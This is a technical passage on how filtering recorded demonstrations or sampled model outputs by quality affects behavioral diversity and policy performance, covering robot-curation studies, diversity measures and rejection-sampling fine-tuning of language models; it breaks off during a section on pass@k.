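A single cutoff can violate the condition because some situations are harder than others. Suppose half the recordings come from an easy kitchen, where pairs earn 80 to 120 points, and half from a difficult one, where the highest possible score is 60. A cutoff at 70 removes every recording from the difficult kitchen, including the best ones.

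Good behavior may also be spread over several recordings. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, some people start in one place, sometimes reach a junction, and always turn the wrong way there. Others start in a second place, reach the same junction, always turn the correct way, and earn a point. Together, the recordings contain every step of a successful route from the first place, but no single recording contains the whole route. A filter that keeps only successful recordings discards every recording that starts in the first place.

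Another example shows how quickly the data requirement can grow. People first choose between two branches with equal probability. On the better branch, each correct step earns 1 point, but people take the correct step only one time in ten. On the worse branch, each correct step earns half a point, and people take the correct step half the time. Earning k points requires k correct steps in a row on the better branch, which has probability 0.1^k, and 2k on the worse branch, which has probability 0.5^(2k) = 0.25^k.

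A moderately strict cutoff therefore favors the worse branch. The better branch's share falls from 50% to 29% with a cutoff of 1 point, to 14% with 2 points, and to 6% with 3 points. Only a score above H/2 reliably identifies the better branch, because no one on the worse branch can score that high. The chance of such a score is at most 10^(−H/2), so the developer needs about 10^(H/2) recordings to see one, which is 100,000 for a 10-step episode and 10 billion for a 20-step episode.

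Brandfonbrener and colleagues give this example for policies trained to aim for a specified return. They note that top-percent cloning may also need to keep only an exponentially small fraction of the data to match the best policy. Dynamic programming, which values each action partly by the situation it leads to, avoids this problem because it can combine good steps from different recordings, but they found that current neural-network versions are often unstable.

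The problem also appeared in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The recorded movements were mostly random, so almost any path to the goal lost more points in the ring than it gained inside. Policies trained to aim for high returns never learned to earn a positive score.

### Separating selection from having less data

A cutoff changes the mix of behavior and also shrinks the dataset. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, top-percent cloning keeps a fraction ρ of N trajectories, so the policy learns from only ρN. One term in their upper bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the fourth root of 1/(ρN), so keeping a tenth of the data makes that term about 1.8 times as large. A filtered policy may therefore do worse than an unfiltered one even if the filter selected good trajectories.

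Filtering makes the dataset smaller as well as more selective, so developers usually add a size-matched control, a random subset as large as the filtered one. They train one policy on the full data, one on the random subset and one on the filtered subset. The difference between the first two policies measures the effect of having less data, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of selection.

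In the three-style example, a random choice of 48 contributors would miss style C only about once in 1,100 draws, so selection almost certainly caused the style to disappear after filtering. If the developer kept only 10 contributors, a random choice would miss style C about a third of the time, so its absence would be weak evidence that the filter removed it.

The control must sample the same unit that the filter selects. A random half of all trajectories includes some from nearly every contributor, whereas a contributor filter removes people entirely. The filtered dataset should therefore be compared with data from randomly chosen contributors who together recorded about as many trajectories. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw may be unusually good or bad.

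*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of control for robot demonstrations, although it selects for diversity instead of quality. When the robot had to move a can, policies trained on the diverse subsets beat policies trained on random subsets of the same size, even with very few demonstrations. When it had to place a square nut, there was no clear difference between the two when the subsets were small.

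They also report correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between a dataset's entropy and the success of the resulting policy. This is weaker evidence because the datasets differ in size, and larger datasets tend to have higher entropy and produce better results.

Sample size also affects measured diversity. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, retrained the language model GPT-2 on its own text nine times and counted the distinct words it produced. In the first 13,000 words of output, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. In longer samples from the same models, the difference was 43%. A comparison of filtered and unfiltered policies should therefore use the same number of episodes or answers from each.

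### Repeated filtering

Applying the same cutoff twice to the same recordings changes nothing the second time. In many training pipelines, though, the clone produces new behavior, and the developer filters that and trains again. If each style's pass rate stays the same from round to round, its share after t rounds is proportional to

original share × (pass rate)^t

The table applies this to the two earlier examples.

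| Rounds of filtering | Shares of A, B and C | Effective styles | Shares of the 80–20 styles | Effective styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.45 | 80%, 20% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0% | 1.46 | 50%, 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 96%, 4%, 0% | 1.18 | 20%, 80% | 1.65 |
| 3 | 99%, 1%, 0% | 1.06 | 6%, 94% | 1.25 |

The filter increases diversity in the first round, undoes that gain by the second, and narrows behavior from the third onward. Measuring diversity after only one round would give the wrong impression of the trend.

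Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a gentler kind of selection. They had image generators in mind, where a user sees several pictures, picks one, and the chosen picture ends up in the training data of a later model. An output x with reward r(x) is more likely to win if its reward is higher, but a worse one can also win. With many candidates per choice, each round changes the model's distribution as follows:

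p_next(x) = p(x) × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r)

Small differences in reward compound over rounds. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows 2.7-fold in ten rounds and 148-fold in fifty. When each choice is among only K candidates, no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, under repeated selection, the distribution converges to the outputs with the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to each other. Two equally rewarded routes that start at 80% and 20% would stay at those shares. In their analysis, selection removes variety only where rewards differ, but real scores seldom tie exactly. The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution and learns it perfectly.

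Learning from a finite sample reduces variety even when rewards are equal. If each generation learns the exact frequencies in n random samples from the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks to 1 − 1/n of its previous value each round, on average. With 50 samples, it falls by about 18% over ten rounds. Srivastava traces this one-way loss to earlier theory by Seddik and colleagues.

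Training details can narrow behavior even without a quality filter. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model that trained repeatedly on its own answers. In the standard setup, sampling left out the least likely words and the model trained on each answer twice. The model kept only about 80% of its entropy each round. With exact sampling and a single training pass, entropy stayed flat (0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later). A fair test of repeated filtering therefore needs a second loop that uses the same sampling and training but selects answers at random.

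Pooling data from earlier rounds slows the narrowing but does not stop it. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a robot training loop that collects attempts, keeps the successful ones, adds them to the successes from earlier rounds and retrains. In the three-style example, pooling two equally large rounds this way would leave style B with 7.6% of the data, compared with 3.9% if the developer used only the latest round.

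Adding original data back in each round limits how far any behavior's share can fall. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, if half of each training set comes from the original distribution, every behavior keeps at least half its original share, so a style that began at 10% can't fall below 5%. The average reward still ends up higher than at the start.

Another option is to vary the score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that picks one of two rewards at random for each selection. If each reward strongly favors a different group of outputs, both groups survive, and their shares approach the frequencies with which the loop uses the two rewards, regardless of how common each group was at the start. The result assumes that outputs that aren't near the top on either reward become less common every round, so it does not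 protect an all-rounder who comes second on both.

Random disagreement among judges is different from two distinct standards. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds fluctuations in individual preferences to Ferbach and colleagues' model and still finds convergence to a top-scoring set.

These formulas only reweight existing behavior, but a trained network can also produce new behavior. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, the variety of solutions grew over the first two rounds of filtering, then leveled off or fell.

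### Measures of diversity

The effective number of styles belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds:

D_q = (Σ share^q)^{1/(1 − q)}

With q = 0, the formula counts every kind that appears, however rare. As q approaches 1, it gives the exponential of the entropy. With q = 2, it gives one divided by the chance that two random picks are of the same kind, so common kinds affect the result most. In the three-style example, filtering reduces the result from 3 to 2 for q = 0, from 2.45 to 1.46 for q = 1, and from 2.17 to 1.28 for q = 2.

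Different measures of diversity don't always move together. In Srivastava's experiment, the final model used fewer distinct words but used them more evenly, and the effective number for q = 2 nearly doubled. Someone who reported only that number would conclude that diversity had increased, even though many words had disappeared. The count or another low-order measure is more informative about rare behavior, though it also depends most heavily on sample size.

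All these numbers depend on how the analyst categorizes behavior. If the categories are "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", the numbers won't reflect a change in how cooks use the pots.

Measures of diversity also depend on whether the analyst looks at each situation separately or pools them. Srivastava measured a language model's next-word probabilities in 200 fixed contexts, at a sampling temperature so low that the model almost always chooses its most probable word. Within a typical context it had about 1.1 effective choices, but the average distribution over all contexts had about 50. Similarly, a cook who always does the same thing in the same situation will still use all six actions in an episode. To find out whether a policy has more than one way of acting, the analyst has to compare its actions in the same situation.

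The Vendi Score avoids fixed categories. It starts with a number for the similarity of each pair of outputs, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The analyst puts these numbers in an n-by-n table, divides by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that sum to one and show how the outputs group together. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(− Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

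The score is 1 if all n outputs are identical and n if they are all completely different. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes the score as the effective number of dissimilar elements in a sample, and later studies often call these elements modes.

The standard Vendi Score, like the exponential of entropy, can be insensitive to rare kinds. In an example in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), adding a few black squares to a collection of three other kinds of shape leaves the score at about 3, although the collection now has four kinds. Versions of the score with q below 1 reflect the new kind more reliably.

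The score can also miss differences that its similarity measure ignores. Sirigiri and colleagues compare robot trajectories with a method that ignores speed along the path, which lets them compare demonstrations of different lengths. But in a shared kitchen, a cook who waits for a partner to pass and one who walks straight ahead may follow the same path, and the difference in timing determines whether the cook and partner collide.

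A simpler measure is mean pairwise distance, the average difference between two outputs, but once there are several distinct kinds of output, adding more raises it only slightly. If outputs of different kinds are at distance 1 and outputs of the same kind are at distance 0, the average is about 0.5 for two equally common kinds and about 0.9 for ten, while the effective number of kinds increases fivefold, from 2 to 10.

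In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures that compare texts using embeddings, which represent each text as a point in a space. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them, and how different the topics were. No measure responded to just one of these properties. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives.

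The results also changed with the embedding, and an embedding designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic. Su and colleagues tested the measures on Wikipedia text and simulated points, so their ranking of the measures may not hold for games or robots.

### Error removal and narrowing among good behaviors

A filter that removes mistakes will reduce total diversity, because mistakes are a form of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate this effect from the loss of variety among good behaviors. They sample 16 answers to each question and measure diversity across all the answers (Dₐ) and across only the correct ones (D_c). The gap between the two reflects the variety of errors, while a fall in D_c measures the variety lost among correct answers. In their tests of language models, the loss among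 correct answers ranged from under 10% to 83% of the total loss, depending on the task.

To apply the same calculation to the three-style example, suppose cooks who use style C always block their partners, while A and B both work well. The effective number of styles falls from 2.45 to 1.46 when the baseline is all contributors, and from 1.89 to 1.46 when it is only successful contributors. About half of the entropy loss comes from removing C and half from the shift from B to A.

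If C is a rare but successful style that scores poorly for some other reason, all of the lost diversity is among good behaviors. The filter keeps the same people whether or not C works, so the developer has to judge whether it works before deciding if losing it is harmful.

That judgment is harder in teamwork than in mathematics, because success depends on the partner. A cook who moves counterclockwise but plays only with clockwise partners appears to make mistakes. Counting a behavior as successful if it works with at least one reasonable partner would keep counterclockwise play in the comparison, but this requires tests with several kinds of partner.

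The number of correct answers also affects comparisons of their diversity, because the Vendi Score can't exceed the number of answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues' original model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, compared with about 15 for the models after further training. The trained models could therefore reach a higher maximum score, but they scored lower, at 1.3 to 1.6 effective modes compared with 1.7. The calculation excludes questions with fewer than two correct answers, so it gives the least information about the hardest questions.

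Karouzos and colleagues also caution that they measure how much variety a model has lost, but not which perspectives have disappeared. A model could score high by expressing one opinion in many ways, or score low while still expressing a few distinct opinions that matter.

Finally, none of these measures can identify adaptability unless the analyst also records what the partner does. A cook who picks a direction at random and one who follows the partner's direction may each go clockwise half the time, so both would have an effective number of 2.

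## Filtered demonstrations in games and robotics

Researchers who propose new ways of learning from recorded behavior often compare them with filtered behavior cloning, which clones only the trajectories whose outcome passes a cutoff. This method takes little compute and is sometimes hard to beat. Whether it outperforms cloning all the data depends on how much the rejected trajectories would have harmed the policy and how much the policy could have learned from them.

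### When a cutoff should help

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive a limit on how far a cloned policy falls short of the best possible one. They describe the data with a coefficient, C*. For each action in each situation, they divide how often the optimal policy would do it by how often it appears in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 if the data came from the optimal policy and grows if the data rarely show something that policy does. If no episode can earn more than one point, the shortfall is at most about

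(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

Here H is the effective length of the task, |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of recorded steps. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is the performance lost by copying imperfect people, and the second is the performance lost in situations that the data don't contain.

A filter that keeps a fraction α of the data increases the second term to |S|H/(αN). With expert data the first term is already zero, so filtering only makes the limit worse. With mixed data, filtering can lower C*, and rearranging the formula shows that it improves the limit if C* falls by more than

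2(|S|/N)(1/α − 1)

With 100 recorded steps per possible situation, keeping half the data is justified only if it lowers C* by more than 0.02, and keeping a tenth only if it lowers C* by more than 0.18. With five steps per situation, these thresholds rise to 0.4 and 3.6. A strict cutoff is therefore easier to justify when the dataset is large.

In this analysis, if the filter removes every example of an action the optimal policy needs, C* becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, but losing a second, equally good method does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose half the cooks walk clockwise and half counterclockwise, both groups earn the same, and the optimal policy in the formula always walks clockwise. C* is then 2, and dropping the counterclockwise cooks lowers it to 1, which improves the limit even though the policy would earn no more than before.

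Kumar and colleagues showed that the cleanest data are not always the most useful, though their main experiments didn't test filtered cloning. They used CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of actions from recorded rewards instead of copying the actions. In three simulated grasping tasks, CQL succeeded in 24% to 52% of attempts after training on expert data. With an equal amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts, it succeeded in 86% to 92%. The algorithm could learn from the failures what to avoid. A cloned policy would have imitated them, so whether it makes sense to discard failures depends partly on the learning method.

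### An early test on a real robot

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) found no support for filtering in a test with a real robot arm. For *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, they recorded 616 attempts to pick up a heavy glass lid and place it on a chopping board. They ranked the attempts by score and trained policies by behavior cloning on different fractions of them.

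| Attempts kept | Number | Average score of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 616 | 0.818 |
| Top 90% | 548 | 0.789 |
| Top 70% | 426 | 0.789 |
| Top 50% | 304 | 0.723 |

In three easier tasks (reaching, sliding and lifting), dropping the lowest-scoring 10% also reduced the average, by 0.02 to 0.04.

These differences are small compared with the noise. Scores varied between attempts with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the researchers tested each filtered policy only 12 times. The gap of 0.095 between the top half and the full data has a standard error of about 0.07. There was also little to filter out, because the recordings came from a scripted controller that usually succeeded. Without a size-matched control, the test can't show whether any drop came from which recordings the filter kept or from having too few of them.

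In another experiment in the same study, Zhou and colleagues removed data by situation instead of score. They dropped every sliding attempt in which the lid started in the center of the table, then tested policies from that position. The cloned policy's score fell from 0.791 to 0.764, while three offline reinforcement learning methods did no worse than when trained on all the data. The drop may have been small because the policies still had examples from both sides of the gap. A cutoff that removed the hardest starting positions at the edge of the table would leave neighboring examples on only one side.

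### Filtering for predictable actions

Later work turned to datasets in which every demonstration succeeds, so outcomes alone can't rank them. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, look for actions that are easy to predict from the situation but differ between situations. They measure this with mutual information:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

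H(A) is the entropy of all the actions pooled, and H(A | S) is the average entropy of the actions within a situation. The method, DemInf, first compresses images and movements into short numerical codes. It then compares each recorded step with its nearest neighbors to estimate how much the step contributes to the mutual information, averages these contributions over each demonstration, and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

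The second term lowers the score when people act differently in the same situation, even if both actions are good. Suppose cooks reach two junctions equally often. At the first, half turn left and half turn right, and at the second everyone turns right. The mutual information is 0.31 bits. Keeping only the cooks who turn left at the first junction raises it to 1 bit, while keeping only those who turn right lowers it to zero, because everyone then turns right at both junctions. The measure would be higher for the cooks who turn left, regardless of which direction works better.

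Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on RoboMimic, a collection of simulated robot tasks with 100 demonstrations from each of three skill levels. In a can-moving task, policies trained on the filtered data outperformed policies trained on all 300 demonstrations by more than 10%.

The researchers also made two datasets with a real robot arm. In half of the demonstrations, the operator deliberately made a mistake, such as dropping the object or taking a long detour. They trained policies on the top half by DemInf score, on a random half, and on all the data. In both tasks, policies trained on the DemInf half did better than those trained on the random half. But in the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better still.

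Each half contained only 30 of the 60 pen demonstrations. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the robot needed the extra demonstrations, even though many were poor, to learn a useful representation of what it saw. The comparison with the random half shows that the filter selected good demonstrations, but the loss of data outweighed the benefit. Each policy had only 15 attempts, so a slight difference is weak evidence.

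Because the mistakes were deliberate, the study mainly tests error removal. It shows little about what happens when a filter must choose among several good methods, and it reports quality and success rather than how many methods remained after filtering.

DemInf scores every step but drops only whole demonstrations. The exact moment when the gripper should close is harder to predict than free movement toward an object. In the skilled operators' demonstrations of the square-nut task, the scores are lowest around the grasp. A filter applied to individual steps could therefore discard the grasp, which matters most to the task, and keep the easy approach.

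### Strategies that people can use but robots can't

A method that works well for a person may fail when a robot copies it. The person may be able to see something that the robot's cameras don't show, such as a part hidden behind the gripper. Hejna and colleagues point out that this sets a minimum on how unpredictable the actions look to the robot:

H(A | S) ≥ I(A; Z | S)

Here Z is the hidden information, and the right-hand side measures how closely the person's actions depend on it once the visible situation is known. A better-placed camera could lower this minimum, but more demonstrations of the same kind cannot.

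Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's own failures to find such methods. Their procedure, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run versions of the policy saved at several points in training and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a classifier to tell situations in successful attempts from situations in failed ones.
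4. Apply the classifier to the original demonstrations, drop those that look more like failures, and train again.

All the original demonstrations succeeded. In a simulated task where two arms inserted a peg into a socket, some demonstrations used grips that could hide the parts from the overhead camera. In a real task, the filter tended to remove demonstrations that gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. In another task, it tended to remove those that approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side.

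For a simulated task with a square nut, Chen and colleagues mixed human demonstrations with scripted ones that held the nut differently. Demo-SCORE removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four real tasks, it rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The main experiments include no random subsets of the same size, but removing demonstrations at random usually makes a policy worse, so having less data is unlikely to explain gains this large.

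Some narrowing is useful because it can raise a policy's success rate. Suppose a policy uses method A in 60% of attempts, with a 95% success rate, and method B in the other 40%, with a 60% success rate. It succeeds 81% of the time overall. Removing B raises this to 95%.

Suppose an obstacle makes A impossible in a fifth of attempts. The policy that can only use A succeeds 76% of the time, and the policy that picks at random succeeds about 70% of the time, so variety alone still doesn't help. A policy that uses A when possible and B otherwise succeeds 88% of the time. The main harm of removing B is that it rules out this third policy, and a test where A is always possible would not detect that loss.

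Chen and colleagues note that a strategy may perform poorly because the data contain too few examples of it. Demo-SCORE then removes those examples, even though collecting more might have made the strategy reliable. This is a particular risk for a skilled contributor who works differently from everyone else, because the first policy has little chance to learn that person's method. The policy's failures then count against the contributor's demonstrations.

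Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may reduce the range of situations a policy can handle. They recommend using the filter in the last stage of training on a particular task, after training on broader data.

### Smoothness and random subsets

Demo-SCORE needs test runs on a robot, which take time. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, propose a faster filter, RINSE, based on the observation that skilled human movements tend to be smooth. It has two measures: Spectral Arc Length (SAL), which rates how regular the robot's speed is by breaking the speed into frequencies, and Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED), which measures how far the recorded movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself.

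In a simulated task called Transport, which requires two robot arms, using SAL to select 50 of 300 demonstrations raised success from 39% to 55%. In another task, Tool Hang, using SAL to select half of 200 demonstrations raised success from 63% to 71%, but using TED to select half lowered it to 58%. A developer who had to choose a measure in advance could therefore have chosen one that lowered success.

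These simulated tests did not include random subsets, but the tests on a real robot did. The table gives success rates for filtering by TED and lists the effects of having less data and of selection separately, in percentage points.

| Task and demonstrations kept | All data | Random subset | TED subset | Effect of less data | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Block, 150 of 200 | 68% | 64% | 80% | −4 | +16 |
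| Push Block, 100 of 200 | 68% | 59% | 88% | −9 | +29 |
| Push Block, 50 of 200 | 68% | 52% | 84% | −16 | +32 |
| Pick and Place, 40 of 80 | 76% | 55% | 76% | −21 | +21 |

In Pick and Place, the filter chose much better demonstrations than random selection would have, and this exactly made up for losing half the data. Comparing only the filtered and full data would therefore show no effect. Each policy had 25 attempts, so one more success or failure changes its success rate by 4 points.

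*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) examined what the two measures respond to. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good demonstration ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 200 demonstrations of the can task, SAL distinguished better from worse operators with an AUROC of 0.952, while demonstration length alone reached 0.957. SAL gives longer recordings worse scores, and better operators took 143 steps on average, compared with 304 for worse ones. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL's AUROC fell to 0.628. Average jerk, a simpler measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, reached 0.896.

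Bassi also trained policies on the selected data for the can task. With one type of cloned policy and ten training runs per condition, policies trained on TED subsets succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for random subsets of the same size. SAL and jerk made no clear difference. With a different type of policy, TED again ranked last, although five runs were too few to confirm the gap. Jerk beat both random selection and no filtering with this second type.

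These results don't directly contradict Kulkarni and colleagues' real-robot results. Bassi wrote his own version of TED from the published description and trained policies on only one task. Kulkarni and colleagues also intended the measures for demonstrations that had already succeeded, while some of Bassi's tests included failures. In those failures, the arm often hovered with small movements that a smooth curve can fit closely, so these failures scored well on TED.

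For an artificial example in the same audit, Bassi constructed a smooth pick-and-place movement, a copy at half the speed, and a copy with a correction in which the gripper lifts, shifts sideways and descends again. The slow copy scored worst on SAL, and the copy with the correction scored worst on TED. A smoothness filter may therefore remove people who work slowly but well or who show how to recover from a bad approach.

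### A minority strategy that quality scores removed

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a lost strategy. In its TuckBox task, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place. The rest picked it up and moved it first. For the tests, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, but the robot couldn't see the change. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time.

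Filtering by quality score did not help. DemInf and a quality score that Agia and colleagues designed both gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower scores because those movements varied more. Policies trained on the selected data still slid the object instead of picking it up.

CUPID instead estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. It runs the policy several times, gives each run τ a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure, and scores each demonstration ξ as

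score(ξ) = average over runs of R(τ) × A(τ, ξ)

A(τ, ξ) estimates how much more probable the actions taken in that run would become if the demonstration had more weight in training. The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing the training data without retraining the policy.

When every run fails, R is always −1, and the demonstrations that contributed most to those runs get the lowest scores. In TuckBox, these were sliding demonstrations. Removing them, or adding new demonstrations with high scores, produced policies that picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. These policies did about as well as those trained on data selected with knowledge of which strategy was robust.

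The result depends on having test runs with the altered bin. If sliding had always worked in the test runs, the same calculation would have rated the sliding demonstrations as helpful. Researchers can use failures alone to identify which demonstrations made the policy fail, but not to confirm that the other strategy works, since the policy has never used it.

A second task shows a similar weakness in quality scores. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. The original policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID raised this to 84% by removing demonstrations that reinforced the false connection. Quality scores were higher for the steadier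 horizontal pulls, and filtering by them barely improved success.

In both tasks the robot needed a behavior that looked worse on a general measure of quality. Agia and colleagues could detect this because they labeled the strategies and tested under conditions where the choice of strategy mattered. Most of the other robot studies report success under conditions similar to the demonstrations, where one reliable method is enough.

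### Different results from similar data

How much a filter helps also varies by task. In Agia and colleagues' simulated tests, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best results in lifting a cube, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance in the square-nut task. But Hejna and colleagues report that filtering with DemInf beat training on the full data for the square nut, and Kulkarni and colleagues scored 75% with only 50 of 300 demonstrations, compared with 76% with all of them. All three groups used RoboMimic's demonstrations from operators of mixed skill.

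The type of policy may explain part of the disagreement. Agia et al. and Kulkarni et al. used diffusion policies, which can represent several distinct movements for the same situation. Hejna et al. used a simpler network for this test. A network that outputs a single movement and minimizes squared error will learn the average of the demonstrations. If half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into the obstacle. Removing either group's demonstrations helps such a network, even though both routes are good.

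A filter can therefore raise success by removing variety that the model couldn't represent, and the same filter may do little for a more flexible model. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two studies with diffusion policies also disagree about how much data the square-nut task needs.

The task in which Sirigiri and colleagues' diverse subsets beat random ones was moving a can, where DemInf also succeeded after filtering for predictability. Paths can differ because the can starts in a different place, or because people use different methods from the same place. A diverse subset may help mainly by covering more starting positions, while DemInf penalizes different actions in similar situations, so both approaches can improve a policy on the same task.

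To separate these two kinds of variety, researchers would have to start the robot from the same position many times and count the different methods that succeed. A success rate averaged over starting positions can't separate the two kinds.

### Selection by player rating

Online games make it easy to choose contributors by skill because players already have ratings. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) is a benchmark for learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games. It keeps games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%. A rating usually sums up many games against different opponents, so luck affects it less than an average over a few recordings.

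A rating still depends on what other players do. A strategy that beats the most popular style can earn a high rating even if it has an obvious weakness that few opponents exploit. A good strategy can also earn a low rating, as with the counterclockwise cooks, who scored lower because most people walked the other way. In a competitive game, a low-rated player may have an unusual opening that is very effective against one style, and a cutoff on the overall rating would remove it.

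The benchmark gives the policy the player's rating as an input, so the policy can learn how behavior differs with skill above the cutoff. It also tests agents against several opponents, which is more informative than testing against one, but averaging the results can hide a serious weakness. An agent that wins 90%, 90% and 30% of its games against three opponents has the same average as one that wins 70% against each, and only its worst result shows the weakness. Doing well against all three still doesn't prove that an agent has several strategies, because a single sound one may beat them all.

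The cutoff also applies to the whole dataset, so comparisons between agents trained on it can show which learning method works best above 3500, but not what data from the other 78% of players would have added.

Zhang and colleagues did the opposite in their chess experiments, removing players above a maximum rating. Their model succeeded with a maximum of 1000 but not 1500, which they attribute to variety in the data. But raising the maximum changes both skill and variety, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects.

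Filtering could improve the players in a dataset and still hurt the model trained on it. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among three different mistakes, with 20% making each. A model that always picks the most common move will pick the best one. Now suppose a filter keeps only stronger players, of whom 45% find the best move and 55% make the same tempting mistake. The model will now pick that mistake every time, even though a larger share of the players find the best move.

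With the same filter, a model that chooses moves in proportion to how often people played them would choose correctly 45% of the time instead of 40%. A developer therefore needs to know both how good the contributors are and how the policy will choose its actions before setting a cutoff.

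## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning of language models

A language model can supply its own demonstrations. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples several responses to each prompt from the model, keeps the best or correct ones, and trains the model on them. The loss is the same as in behavior cloning. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the steps:

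1. Choose the prompts, often from an earlier stage of training.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more.
3. Score every response with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can do this instead.
4. Keep the highest-scoring responses.
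5. Train the model to predict them.

Developers often repeat the process, sampling from the newly trained model each time.

If the developer keeps every correct response, the relative frequencies of the correct responses to a prompt don't change. For example, if a model solves a problem with algebra twice as often as with a diagram, its training data will have the same two-to-one ratio. In theory, this filter removes errors without reducing the diversity of correct responses.

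Keeping only the highest-scoring response to each prompt can greatly reduce the variety of solution methods in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and diagrams half the time, and both methods always give the correct answer, but the reward model scores algebra slightly higher. The filter then keeps a diagram solution only if all N sampled responses use diagrams, which has probability 0.5^N. That is 6% with 4 responses and 0.1% with 10, so sampling more responses per prompt leaves fewer diagram solutions in the data.

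### One cutoff per prompt or one for all

The developer can apply a cutoff to each prompt separately or to all the responses together. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives an average score of 0.76. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall raises the average to 0.78, but two of them answer the same prompt, so one prompt drops out of the data.

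Keeping every correct answer also applies the same standard to all prompts, so easy prompts supply most of the data. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 responses to each of 100 counting puzzles. The 34 hardest puzzles supplied 595 of the 7,961 training responses, or about 7%, and five puzzles had no correct response.

A separate cutoff for each prompt keeps every prompt in the data, but if all the responses to a prompt are wrong, it keeps a wrong one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared separate cutoffs with a single fixed cutoff on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models that judged their own answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the top fifth of responses to each problem were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than unfiltered responses, and responses that passed the fixed cutoff were 6.1 points more accurate. For a 14-billion-parameter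 model of the same family, both filters lowered accuracy, by 5.6 points with the separate cutoffs and 1.1 points with the fixed one. These figures don't measure the variety of the kept answers.

### pass@k and majority voting

Researchers often test whether lost variety has a cost by sampling many responses from the trained model. The chance that a single response is correct is called pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k responses is correct is called pass@k. If each response to a problem is correct with probability p, then

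pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, p is unknown. Researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k responses includes at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct responses out of 16, the estimate is 25% for pass@1 and 73% for pass@4.

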